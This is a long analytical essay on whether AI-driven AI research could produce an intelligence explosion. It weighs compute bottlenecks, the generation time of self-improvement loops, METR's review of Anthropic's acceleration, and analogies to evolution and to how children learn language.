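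They imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much labour. With the same number of chips, progress rises only with the square root of labour, a factor of 30. Allowing for researchers duplicating each other's work lowers this to about 15. The extra copies contribute a factor of 2.8 and the extra speed a factor of 5.5, so faster thinking helps more than the same increase in the number of researchers.

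Suppose instead that experiments can't be replaced, every idea needs one experiment of a fixed size, and the chips are already fully in use. Having 900 times as many ideas then helps only by letting researchers choose the best ones to test. Cunningham and colleagues report that Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how far labour can replace experimental computation, using changes in the relative prices of the two, but the findings were inconclusive.

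The bottleneck may not be absolute. As training efficiency improves, an experiment of a given size needs less computation, so the same chips can run more of them. AI researchers could find bugs before starting a run, stop it once the answer was clear, and analyse each result more thoroughly. They could also rely more on small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth as much computation. Davidson and Houlden cite interviews in which human researchers guessed that they would progress only 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computation.

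These arguments are weaker if the important experiments have to be nearly as large as the best current training run. Improvements in efficiency don't let a company run more of these experiments if it uses the savings to train larger models. Small experiments can also mislead, as they did when OpenAI worked out how to balance network size and data. The interviewed researchers imagined having somewhat fewer chips per person, but a company with hundreds of thousands of AI researchers would have thousands of times fewer chips for each one.

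Davidson and Houlden reasonably reply that the computation available for experiments has grown quickly, but so has the size of the leading models, so the number of full-sized experiments that companies can run has probably not grown much. If progress didn't depend on running more of these experiments, stopping the growth of computation might slow progress less than the historical trend suggests. Controlled experiments could help settle this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computation and compare their progress, though they admit this would be expensive.

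### Parts with low ceilings

If AI improves only some parts of the training procedure, progress can speed up for a while and then stall, as in the earlier two-step example. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt".

When the two steps use equal resources, a 1% efficiency gain in the one that AI can improve raises overall efficiency by about 0.5%. Once that step is ten times as efficient, it uses about 9% of the total resources, so another 1% gain adds only about 0.09%. AI could still be improving the step faster than ever, but this would hardly affect the next model.

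A part can also have its own limit, like the kernel that already runs at 50% efficiency and so can become at most twice as fast. Someone who measured the loop while AI was speeding up such kernels might find it above the threshold and mistakenly forecast years of acceleration.

The learning algorithm as a whole may still have a lot of room to improve. Davidson and Houlden guess that training efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten after AI takes over the research, though they call this estimate massively uncertain. An argument for a long acceleration therefore has to explain how AI would keep finding new parts to improve as the old ones reached their limits. Finding a new architecture would probably do more to sustain the acceleration than tuning kernels, but it is harder to check, so it may be one of the last jobs that AI learns to do well.

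### What the public measures track

People often cite several different measures as evidence that AI is improving itself. Few of them measure the learning algorithm:

| Measure | What it tracks |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Capability on benchmarks, whether it came from better training or more chips |
| METR's time horizon | Capability on longer tasks, with the same mixture of causes |
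| Share of code that AI writes | Who does one part of the work |
| Share of research that Claude leads | How much of the research a company delegates |
| Engineers' estimates of their own speed-up | Research productivity, as people perceive it |
| Computation needed to match an old model | Training efficiency |

METR's *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes in 50% of attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Like Epoch's index, it measures a trained system. Both would rise if a company ran the same learning algorithm on more chips, so they are good measures of C, at least for tasks that are easy to score, but only indirect evidence about A.

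The share of code that AI writes measures neither. If writing code took up a third of researchers' time and AI did all of it instantly, they would finish their work 1.5 times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. No one has shown as large an increase in the pace of AI progress. Some of the extra code may be longer than it needs to be, or belong to projects that weren't worth doing when people had to write the code themselves.

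Anthropic also publishes a broader measure, which covers more of the research process than writing code. The company says Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). But Claude led this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The figure is also weak evidence about the pace of research. Claude could lead a quarter of the work because it does that quarter much better than people, or because the work is routine and people are glad to hand it over.

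Cunningham and colleagues cite a test of judgement that is more relevant to the feedback loop. Anthropic compared decisions that AI researchers and Claude made about what to do next. Claude models released in 2025 made the better decision about 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Choosing better experiments would partly relieve a shortage of chips, which writing more code would not. The comparison doesn't show how much more quickly the better choices improve training efficiency.

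The most direct public measures of training efficiency use small models. According to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 per year. For leading models, outsiders have to estimate A from capability and training computation, both of which are uncertain. The public therefore knows much more about C than about A, which makes it tempting to use C in place of A.

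### METR's review of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published a review after gaining access to some of the missing information. Anthropic had let METR interview its staff and see internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the review's main finding, that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

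Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports that METR estimated the speed-up at between 1.3 and 3 times, compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, it was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of it to the use of AI in research and found that growth in computing power didn't explain it. Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant. In informal polls, some of them estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, much more than the company's overall speed-up.

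This is the best public evidence so far that the loop is having a large effect. But the index measures capability, so the distinction between A and C matters for interpreting it. Suppose capability had been rising by 17 points a year, 10 from more computation and 7 from better training, as in the industry-wide figures above. If the total doubled to 34 points while computation still contributed 10, better training would have to contribute 24, more than three times as much as before. Training efficiency would then have to grow roughly 40-fold a year.

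That is hard to believe, although Anthropic's own figures may differ. At the low end of METR's range, efficiency would have to grow six- or sevenfold a year, which is much more plausible. Alternatively, much of the gain may have been narrow. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement. It also noted that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster.

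Outsiders can't easily check any of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also said METR didn't think AI could yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, but expected that the pace could increase further by default.

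A doubling of pace doesn't show that the loop has passed the threshold. A much better assistant could double researchers' speed once, after which progress might continue at the new speed or slow as easy improvements ran out. Anthropic's staff and chip supply may also have grown during the year, while the threshold is about what would happen if they stopped growing.

A feedback loop could also run through several companies, and figures from one company might not show it. In Burtsev's model, a value above 1 means improvements amplify themselves. Suppose two companies each have a value of 0.7 from their own research and gain another 0.4 from each other's, through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. Neither would pass the threshold alone, but the combined value is 1.1. Companies would weaken this connection if they kept more of their methods secret, as Anthropic did in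 METR's report.

Testing whether a company's feedback loop is strong enough requires measuring how much more research the company gets done when it adopts a slightly better model and changes nothing else. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7 on Epoch's index, so by Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise research productivity by about 15% for the loop to be strong enough. They propose randomised trials to measure such effects. A company could run one by randomly assigning the newer model to some research teams and the older one to the rest, and giving each team the same number of chips.

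## How long one turn of the loop takes

The condition for acceleration is the same whether each better model takes a week or ten years to produce. To predict how fast AI will improve, one also needs the *generation time*, the time from a better system to the next one it helps to make. Ord took the term from subjects such as epidemiology, where it means the average time between one infection and the infections it causes. Here τ (tau) stands for the generation time, since T already stands for training computation.

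A turn through the harness can be short. The Darwin Gödel Machine got through 80 rounds in about two weeks, or roughly one every four hours. A turn through the learning algorithm takes much longer, because it includes a training run:

1. Researchers, human or AI, find a change to the training procedure and test it on small models.
2. The company starts a full training run that uses the change.
3. The run finishes, typically after months for a leading model, and the company fine-tunes and tests the result.
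4. The new model starts looking for the next change.

Until the fourth step, the AI researchers run on the old weights, so they are no better at research than before. However, a more efficient training method reduces the compute needed for their small experiments as soon as they adopt it.

### Five doublings become six

Davidson estimates how much this delay matters in the Forethought research note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He assumes that AI does all the AI research, and that progress would accelerate if retraining took no time. As in his work with Eth, "software" means everything except hardware. He measures acceleration by how many times software has to double before it is improving twice as fast. His best guess is about five, though he thinks it could be as low as two or higher than ten.

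He then adds retraining. Each cycle now consists of a period of research followed by a training run, so a company has to halve both to make the cycle twice as fast. Five doublings of software halve the research time. The company can halve the training time by using one more doubling to shorten the run instead of improving the model, but only if the work can still be split across the chips. Halving the whole cycle takes six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer but doesn't stop.

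The extra doubling that retraining requires matters more in extreme scenarios. If software would otherwise have to double only once for the pace to double, retraining would raise that to twice.

Davidson also built a simple spreadsheet model, which gave a much longer delay. It starts when AI has just taken over the research and software is doubling about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as in 2025. In one version, every improvement helps the AI researchers immediately, while in the other, the company spends half its computation on research and half on training. The results are the number of months until software becomes infinite in the model, though real software would reach some limit first.

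| Software doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | First run took 100 days | First run took 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | Not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Davidson's main example uses three doublings, which is somewhat more explosive than his best guess of five. In that example, retraining lengthens the explosion from 5 months to 16 if the first training run took 100 days, and to 10 months if it took 30 days. He concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs get much shorter beforehand or improvements that need no retraining turn out to be large.

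The two methods give different results because they assume different training times when AI takes over the research. Suppose each new model now needs 12 months of research and 3 months of training. If research becomes ten times as fast, the research phase shrinks to about five weeks. In the first calculation, companies have been shortening their training runs all along, so training takes nine days and the whole cycle takes about six and a half weeks. In the spreadsheet, training still takes about three months, so the cycle takes over four months, nearly three times as long. Retraining is therefore a bigger obstacle if AI takes over research suddenly, before companies have had any reason to shorten their runs.

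The spreadsheet also involves less retraining than the note's title suggests. The company keeps training the same model instead of restarting from random weights, so all the earlier computation still counts. Even so, the model improves more slowly than the training methods. After 60 days, each new unit of training is worth four times as much as at the start, but the model's training as a whole is worth only 1.6 times as much, because most of it used the old methods. Some of the slowdown comes from giving research only half of the chips, not from waiting.

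Davidson mentions another version, by Ege Erdil, in which every model has to start from scratch, which would presumably make the delay longer. Davidson calls his note rough, and he gives two different figures for the increase in effective training after 200 days, 100-fold in the text and 13-fold in a table.

He lists several improvements that don't require retraining from scratch: better prompts, better use of tools, software that turns a model into an agent, quantisation, and perhaps fine-tuning. The table's "no retraining" column applies to these only as long as new ones keep being found. Gains levelled off in most of the harness experiments, so a forecast that uses that column for the whole period needs a reason to expect that later gains won't level off too.

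### Shorter turns and bigger gains

Software can become infinite in Davidson's spreadsheet, as it can in many economic models, because the model treats feedback as continuous, with every tiny improvement immediately contributing to the next. Ord points out that real feedback comes in steps. When a microphone picks up its own speaker, for example, the volume rises in steps because the sound has to travel back to the microphone. If the microphone and speaker are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, which is usually short enough to ignore, but a step of several months is harder to ignore.

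Let τₙ be the length of turn n, and ΔCₙ the amount of capability that the turn adds. Ord proves that capability passes every finite level before some fixed date if, and only if, both of these are true:

- τ₁ + τ₂ + τ₃ + … adds up to a finite number.
- ΔC₁ + ΔC₂ + ΔC₃ + … grows without limit.

If the turn lengths have a finite sum, infinitely many turns fit in before some date. If the gains also have no limit, those turns take capability past any level before that date. If only finitely many turns fit in, capability is still finite, because it has risen by a finite number of finite gains.

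Suppose that the first turn takes 100 days and that every turn doubles the AI's ability:

| Length of later turns | Turns finished by day 500 | Ability on day 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 100 days | 5 | 32 times the start |
| 20% shorter each time | Infinitely many | Infinite |
| 20% shorter each time, but never under 10 days | 15 | About 33,000 times the start |

In the second case, the turns take 100 + 80 + 64 + … days, which adds up to 100/(1 − 0.8) = 500. In the third, the first 11 turns take 457 days. Every later turn takes 10 days, so there is time for four more.

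If the turns don't get shorter, ability stays finite on any given day, however fast the gains grow. Suppose every turn takes 100 days, and the first multiplies ability by 2, the second by 4, the third by 16, and so on, squaring each time. By day 500, ability is about two billion times what it was at the start, which is still finite. If each turn is instead 20% shorter than the last, the size of the gains hardly matters. Adding one point per turn is enough to pass every level by day 500, and so is adding 1 point, then 1/2, then 1/3, and so on.

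It also isn't enough for turns to keep getting shorter. If each turn takes 100 days divided by its number (100, 50, 33, 25 and so on), the lengths approach zero but their total grows without limit. Only 82 turns finish by day 500. Yet from the second turn to the twelfth, these turns are shorter than the ones that shrink by 20%. Someone who had timed the first dozen turns of both processes would probably have picked the wrong one as the process that completes infinitely many turns in a finite time. Ord draws a similar conclusion about elasticities. A measured value above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, but no measurement over a limited period can confirm one or rule it out.

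A company's *doubling time*, meaning how long its AI takes to become twice as capable, can also be misleading, because it can fall without the turns getting shorter. In the example with squared gains, the average doubling time falls from 100 days in the first turn to about six in the fifth, though every turn takes 100 days.

Ord credits Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, with a simple model from 1985 in which each turn is shorter than the last. In the model, AI systems design the chips they run on. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years, but then the designers think twice as fast, so the next takes one year and the one after that six months. Chip speed in the model becomes infinite after four years. In practice, even an infinitely fast designer would have to wait for a factory to make the chips.

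Ord thinks that turns will probably reach a minimum length for reasons like this. If so, he expects progress to start as steady percentage growth at the pace of human research, then speed up as AI does more of the work and turns get shorter. Once turns can't get any shorter, he expects steady percentage growth again, at a much higher rate, before progress levels off as the possible improvements run out.

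This is a strong argument against literal infinity, which hardly anyone in this field expects, but it is much weaker as reassurance. In the example, an AI whose turns shrink to a 10-day minimum is still about 1,000 times as capable on day 500 as one with fixed 100-day turns. Real gains are unlikely to stay at a doubling per turn, but the comparison shows how much can happen before the turns stop getting shorter. Ord himself says that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, a decade of progress at the human pace would take a year, and that this could be dangerous.

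### Loops from seconds to decades

Ord's examples of feedback loops have very different generation times. Redesigning a harness can take seconds, while designing a better way to pre-train models takes months. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that the most advanced chip factories use to print circuits, could take decades. So how fast an AI company can improve itself depends on which loop is being considered.

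Ord doubts that the fastest loop would soon leave the others behind, because the fastest loops change only a tiny part of what makes an AI good at AI research. He expects a fixed model that keeps redesigning its own harness to make some progress and then level off. A useful turn also probably takes longer than seconds. An agent may write a new harness that quickly, but the Darwin Gödel Machine took hours to find out whether a new harness was better.

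Suppose a new model arrives every 100 days and doubles ability, and that work on its harness soon adds another 50% and then stops helping. After five new models, ability is 32 × 1.5 = 48 times that of the starting model with no harness work. If the harness gains compounded too, it would be 3⁵ = 243 times, but harness work would then have to add another 50% with each new model, on top of the earlier harness gains. A fast loop that levels off can still speed up a slow one. A better harness may help the AI find the next change to the learning algorithm sooner, which shortens the research part of the turn but not the training run.

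In July 2026, Ord told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that recursive self-improvement probably wouldn't cause an intelligence explosion, though he emphasised the "probably". His paper doesn't establish this by itself, because its theorem gives the condition that generation times must meet for an explosion, but how short they can get is an empirical question.

### Training further instead of starting again

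Companies can improve a model without starting again from random weights. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the *base model*, the product of pre-training, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. For 18 months, according to the report, nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from further training on top of that model, mostly reinforcement learning. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* reports that OpenAI released a completely retrained model in April 2026, about fourteen months after the previous one. Shayne Longpre, an AI policy researcher at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that much of the progress now comes after a model's release, from fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and more computation per answer.

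This is good evidence that a loop can bring large gains without full retraining, but weaker evidence that a company could avoid full retraining indefinitely. SemiAnalysis says OpenAI had been having problems with pre-training, so it may have kept the old base model partly because it had to. Google, Anthropic and xAI made significant gains from larger pre-training runs over the same period, and OpenAI eventually retrained.

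Further training of an existing model also can't deliver every kind of improvement. A better objective for reinforcement learning can help such a model, but a new architecture usually needs new weights, and a better way to filter the pre-training data does little for a model that has already learned from the unfiltered text. If the most valuable discoveries require training a new model, as the switch to the Transformer did, the company can't use them without waiting for that training to finish.

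Release dates are therefore a poor guide to generation time. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) described AI releases as getting faster, and noted that GPT-5.5 came out only a week after Anthropic's latest model. But those models came from different companies, and some releases update an older base model while others come from a whole new training run. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks.

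### Overlapping runs

Davidson's first calculation assumes that research stops while a model trains, which he acknowledges isn't realistic. Researchers can keep working during a run, and the next run starts with whatever they have found by then. This saves time, but less than it may seem to.

Suppose a run takes 100 days and a company starts a new one every 25 days. After the first 100 days, a new model arrives every 25 days. But the model that finishes on day 100 can influence only runs that start after that, and the earliest of those finishes on day 200. So the company releases models four times as often as it would with one run at a time, but a better model still takes at least 100 days to help produce another. If the supply of chips is fixed, four overlapping runs also get only a quarter of the chips each, so they take longer or produce weaker models.

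Overlap helps most when research takes much longer than training, because the company then wastes little time between finding an improvement and using it. If AI made research very fast, the training run would take up most of each turn, and overlap could not shorten the turn much.

### How short can a training run get?

Companies could instead shorten the runs, as Davidson's first calculation assumes they will. But Epoch AI estimates that training time for leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, so shortening them would mean giving up one source of recent progress.

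Long training runs make sense while progress is fairly slow. If a company cuts a 100-day run to 25 days on the same chips, it uses a quarter of the training computation. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, this lowers the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about nine points. Their figures imply an industry-wide pace of 17 points a year, so regaining nine points takes over six months, much longer than the 75 days saved. If progress were ten times as fast, regaining them would take less than three weeks, and the shorter run would be the better choice.

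Epoch AI's *The longest training run* makes this idea precise. A company that has to finish by some deadline can start early and train for longer, or wait and start with better hardware and methods. If these improve at a continuously compounded rate of g a year, the value of the finished training is proportional to

(length of run) × e^(g × start date)

For a fixed deadline, this is greatest when the run lasts 1/g years. Epoch AI's more recent estimates are that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold for the same money, which gives

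1/(ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.71 years

or about 8.6 months. On current trends, runs will reach that length around 2027. In Davidson's spreadsheet, though, software starts out doubling every month. At that rate the same formula gives about six weeks, so a 100-day run would be far too long. If AI takes over research gradually, companies will have had good reason to shorten their runs by then, and Davidson's 30-day column looks more realistic than his 100-day one. If it happens suddenly, the first AI able to do all the research may still be the product of a long run.

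The formula assumes that a run can't benefit from improvements once it has started. In a discussion of *The longest training run*, one commenter asked whether companies would move a partly trained model to new hardware. Epoch AI now thinks developers can add newly bought chips in the middle of a run, with some engineering effort. Switching to a much better architecture halfway through would be considerably harder.

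There is also a limit on how far extra chips can shorten a run. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that some computations have to wait for earlier ones to finish. In gradient descent, each step starts from the weights that the last step produced. More chips can share the work within a step, or run more experiments side by side, but the steps still have to run in order. If a run needs 100,000 steps and no step can take less than a second, the run takes at least about 28 hours, however many chips the company owns. Better methods could reduce the number of steps, and faster chips could shorten each one.

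Trammell extends the point to research as a whole. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. But he doesn't think this limit is permanent. With better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, people could do many things in parallel that they now have to do in sequence.

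How much the limit matters therefore depends on how quickly these tools improve. If they keep up with growing research effort, an explosion could happen as the usual models predict. If they improve more slowly, an explosion could take longer, or AI might speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell still expects automated research to produce an explosion, whereas Ord expects generation times to stop falling at some point. Hardly anyone has measured how quickly the tools are improving, so it is hard to say who is right. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how much each group achieves in the same time.

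### A delay that slows amplification

Burtsev reaches a conclusion much like Davidson's by a different route. In his model, each improvement in AI helps later research only after a delay. The delay has no effect on whether improvements amplify themselves. That depends on his reproduction number, R, which compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly research gets harder. The delay does limit how fast the amplification can be. However many chips and researchers a company has, the effect of a small improvement can't grow faster than

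ln R / τ

The effect can multiply by at most R in each period of length τ. If R is 1.1 and τ is half a year, the effect grows by at most 10% every six months, or 21% a year. Halving the delay to three months would raise the maximum to 46% a year. More chips and researchers bring growth closer to the maximum, but only a shorter delay or stronger feedback can raise it.

This is compatible with Ord's theorem, which is about whether capability can become infinite by a certain date. Burtsev asks whether a small improvement grows or fades as it goes round the loop. With a fixed delay and R above 1, small improvements grow, but capability stays finite at any given date.

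Even with a six-month delay, a lot can still happen within six months. Burtsev simulated four strengths of feedback, all with a half-year delay. He set artificial general intelligence (AGI) at half of the highest capability possible in the model and artificial superintelligence at 80%. Getting from AGI to superintelligence took 72 years without any feedback and 0.45 years, slightly less than a single delay, with the strongest feedback. Improvements in his model arrive continuously, so those from the previous six months are still taking effect while the AI moves from one level to the other. Burtsev chose the numbers to illustrate the possibilities rather than to make a forecast.

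An actual company might release only one or two models in that time, so outsiders would see the same progress as one or two very large jumps. Ord considers larger jumps between releases one of the dangers of recursive self-improvement, because society would lose the chance to learn from the harm done by AIs of intermediate power.

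## Arguments from evolution and from human learning

Two arguments from biology support the idea that AI could also make a large jump without a feedback loop. The first is that humans can do far more than other apes despite having very similar genes, so a small change to an AI might make an enormous difference. The second is that children learn to talk after hearing far fewer words than language models are trained on, so much better learning algorithms must be possible, and somebody might suddenly find one.

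Both arguments compare people with trained AI systems, but it isn't obvious what in a person corresponds to L and what to f_θ. Different answers lead to different conclusions about speed.

### From apes to humans

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his co-author on a book about superintelligence, make the evolutionary argument in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from If Anyone Builds It. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and humans have no extra part for engineering. The main anatomical difference is that human brains are three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains changed gradually, yet a huge gap in ability opened quickly by evolutionary standards. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intelligence probably has at least one threshold, beyond which a small further increase of the same kind makes a very big difference.

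Soares calls the corresponding event in AI a "sharp left turn". He expects that an AI will at some point start doing very well in fields far from its training, much as people reached the Moon without generations of selection for skill at building rockets. Some people reply that progress will be gradual, because somebody will always have a slightly weaker AI first. Soares answers that measures such as how high animals fly and how much they carry changed sharply once humans built machines.

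Brain size is a poor guide to when this might happen in AI. Yudkowsky and Soares note that GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion weights and that an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion, which is about five fourfold increases in four years. The models improved enormously, but no single step looked like the change from chimpanzee to human. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that nobody knows where the thresholds are, and that language may not be one of them for AI, because AI systems had some of it from the start.

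### Which algorithm is the brain?

People who use the evolutionary argument usually match evolution with training and the brain with the trained network. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, objected to this in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). He proposed matching the genome with the training code instead, and a person's lifetime of learning with the training run:

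| In people | If evolution is like training | If growing up is like training |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | The learning algorithm, L | The engineers who write L |
| The genome | Roughly, the weights | The code for L |
| Learning during a lifetime | Learning in use, as from a prompt | A training run |
| An adult's knowledge and skills | What the model has picked up in use | The learned algorithm, f_θ |

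Byrnes expected people to design the learning algorithm for AGI themselves, as they had designed all the well-known ones, mainly because learning algorithms are poorly suited to automated search. A program that recognises trucks in photographs is too complicated for people to write, but it runs in a fraction of a second, so a search can try it out millions of times. A learning algorithm, by contrast, works by fairly simple principles and can take weeks to run.

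The evidence since then is mixed. An automated search by Oh, Farquhar and colleagues found a learning rule that beat the ones people had written, but only for game-playing agents and within a search that people had designed. Language models also fit the middle column better than Byrnes expected. Gradient descent determines most of their design, nobody can fully explain the resulting models, and they can learn from examples while L is switched off. Byrnes acknowledged that GPT-3 learned in this way, but doubted that this was enough for AGI. People update their knowledge constantly, even during a conversation, and he thought an AGI would probably need to do the same.

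If training is like evolution, a jump could happen during a training run, when the network's own way of learning passes some threshold. The developers might not notice until they tested the model. If training is like a human growing up, the jump starts when somebody changes L, and they then have to wait for a training run, which takes about twenty years for humans.

### Learning that died with each generation

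Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human jump had a cause that AI training lacks. Animals learn throughout their lives, but in his account, their knowledge dies with them and the next generation inherits only genes. Culture gave humans a way to pass some of their knowledge on. Pope estimates how much difference this made:

1. A brain that makes two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one.
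2. Suppose that only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the culture.
3. Culture then still advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

These numbers are guesses, and one update to a brain isn't really comparable to one change in a species' genes. But the gap is so large that his conclusion could hold despite big errors. In terms of θ = L(D, T), Pope claims that L improved smoothly while culture began to supply much better D, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content.

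Pope doesn't think AI developers waste learning on anything like this scale, since they don't train millions of tiny models and delete each one. He doubted that OpenAI's experiments for GPT-4 had used even as much computation as the final training run. That guess may be too low, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024. Even then, the ratio of other computation to final runs would be about nine to one, far below a billion to one.

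A closer parallel may be what a language model learns within a conversation and then loses. Models now often reason at length before they answer, so they may lose more than they did when Pope was writing. Continual learning would let them keep what they learn. However, companies can already save a model's conversations and train on them, so the change would probably be less dramatic than the start of human culture.

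*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls part of Pope's evolutionary history misleading. Other animals also pass on some of what they learn. Young songbirds learn songs from adults, for example, and chimpanzees copy each other's tool use. Something else must explain why human culture kept accumulating, and genes are surely part of it. When psychologists raised chimpanzees in human homes, none learned to talk, so a different L gave a very different result even with similar D.

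In a reply that *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepts that small genetic changes mattered, but argues that chimpanzees' survival hardly depended on inventing technology or accumulating culture, so evolution could easily have missed simple changes that would have made them much better at both. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so they should have missed fewer simple improvements. This argument is persuasive as long as developers measure the right things. If the ability to keep learning for months matters most and their benchmarks barely test it, they could have missed simple improvements too.

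Pope concludes that people shouldn't use evolution at all to forecast AI progress. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that the same standard would rule out most historical comparisons. He is right that a case can still be evidence after it has been explained, but this evidence is fairly weak. It is a single case, in which a slightly better learner achieved far more partly because it could build up a culture over thousands of generations. Language models have already been trained on much of that culture's writing.

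### How much language a child needs

In early 2026 Byrnes remarked to Liron, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, that language models train on tens of thousands of lifetimes' worth of data. A rough calculation supports this. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, or perhaps 27 trillion words. That is about 270,000 times the child's total, or about 50,000 lifetimes of words at the same daily rate.

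The comparison isn't entirely fair to the models, because they also learn dozens of languages, a lot of programming and far more facts than any person knows. Much of their training text teaches them these things rather than how to speak. Still, a teenager can pick up a new subject from a few books, and a gap this large needs some explanation.

One explanation is that children inherit a great deal of structure because evolution did much of the training in advance. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language created one when they came together at school, so some of the ability must be inborn. Byrnes uses the same case to argue that people don't learn mainly by imitation, and that an untrained language model wouldn't produce grammar by itself. One reader countered with a 2017 experiment by Mordatch and Abbeel, in which simulated agents with no language data developed signals with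 consistent meanings because they had to cooperate.

The genome is too small to contain anything like a trained network's weights. It has about three billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes, while the brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so most of the detail has to come from learning. But 750 megabytes is far more than a typical training script, and even a short program can be extremely hard to find.

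Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left to start Safe Superintelligence, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that evolution may have prepared people well for seeing and moving. But he argued that people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared them, so people may simply have a better learning algorithm. He said the same of language, but the argument is weaker there because languages change as each generation learns them, and the ones that survive are those that children find easy to learn.

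Children also learn from richer data than text. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through her eyes as the largest language models were trained on. Seeing a dog surely helps a child learn the word "dog". However, much of what people see is repetitive, and children who are born blind also learn to talk, so vision can't explain most of the difference.

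Differences in computation further complicate the comparison. One rough guess is that a human brain does the equivalent of 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, though estimates vary enormously. If a child's brain does a third of that by age 13, it does about 10^15 operations for each word she hears. Training a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token takes under 10^12 operations per word. So the child's brain may do over a thousand times as much computation per word, although most of it has nothing to do with language.

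Training such a model on 36 trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10^25 operations, or about 70 human lifetimes of computation. The brain's advantage is therefore far smaller in computation than in data, and the model learns many more facts than a person does. AI companies have had plenty of text but too few chips, which gave them good reason to choose methods that save computation rather than data. A new L that learned from as few words as a child would be very valuable where data is scarce. Even if it needed a thousand times as much computation per word, training it on a child's 100 million words would take about 270 times less computation than training today's model. That saving would shrink if the new L had to read more than a child does to become useful at AI research, and would disappear at 27 billion words.

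### A learner instead of an expert

In the same interview, Sutskever objected to imagining AGI as a finished system that already knows how to do every job. By that standard, he said, people aren't general intelligences either, because they know little about most jobs and learn what they need. He imagined a superintelligent fifteen-year-old who is eager to learn but doesn't know much yet. A company would release this learner, and copies of it would become programmers, doctors and so on. He guessed that a system that learns as well as people do was 5 to 20 years away.

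This is close to Turing's child machine, but Sutskever added the idea that copies could pool what they learned in different jobs, which no child can do. If they could, the result might be superintelligent in practice, even if no copy ever improved its own software. Pooling might be harder than it sounds, because although copies can easily exchange notes and data, changes to one copy's weights may not work in another copy that has learned something else.

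People who expect language models to reach AGI often see little difference between a learner and an expert. They argue that if AI systems can build whatever training data and practice environments a new job requires, it doesn't matter whether one calls this learning or research. Byrnes disagrees. To teach an AI to run a restaurant, today's developers might collect thousands of emails from successful owners or build a simulated restaurant, whereas a person who opens a restaurant does neither. Collecting the data or building the simulation can be slow, and for some jobs the data doesn't exist.

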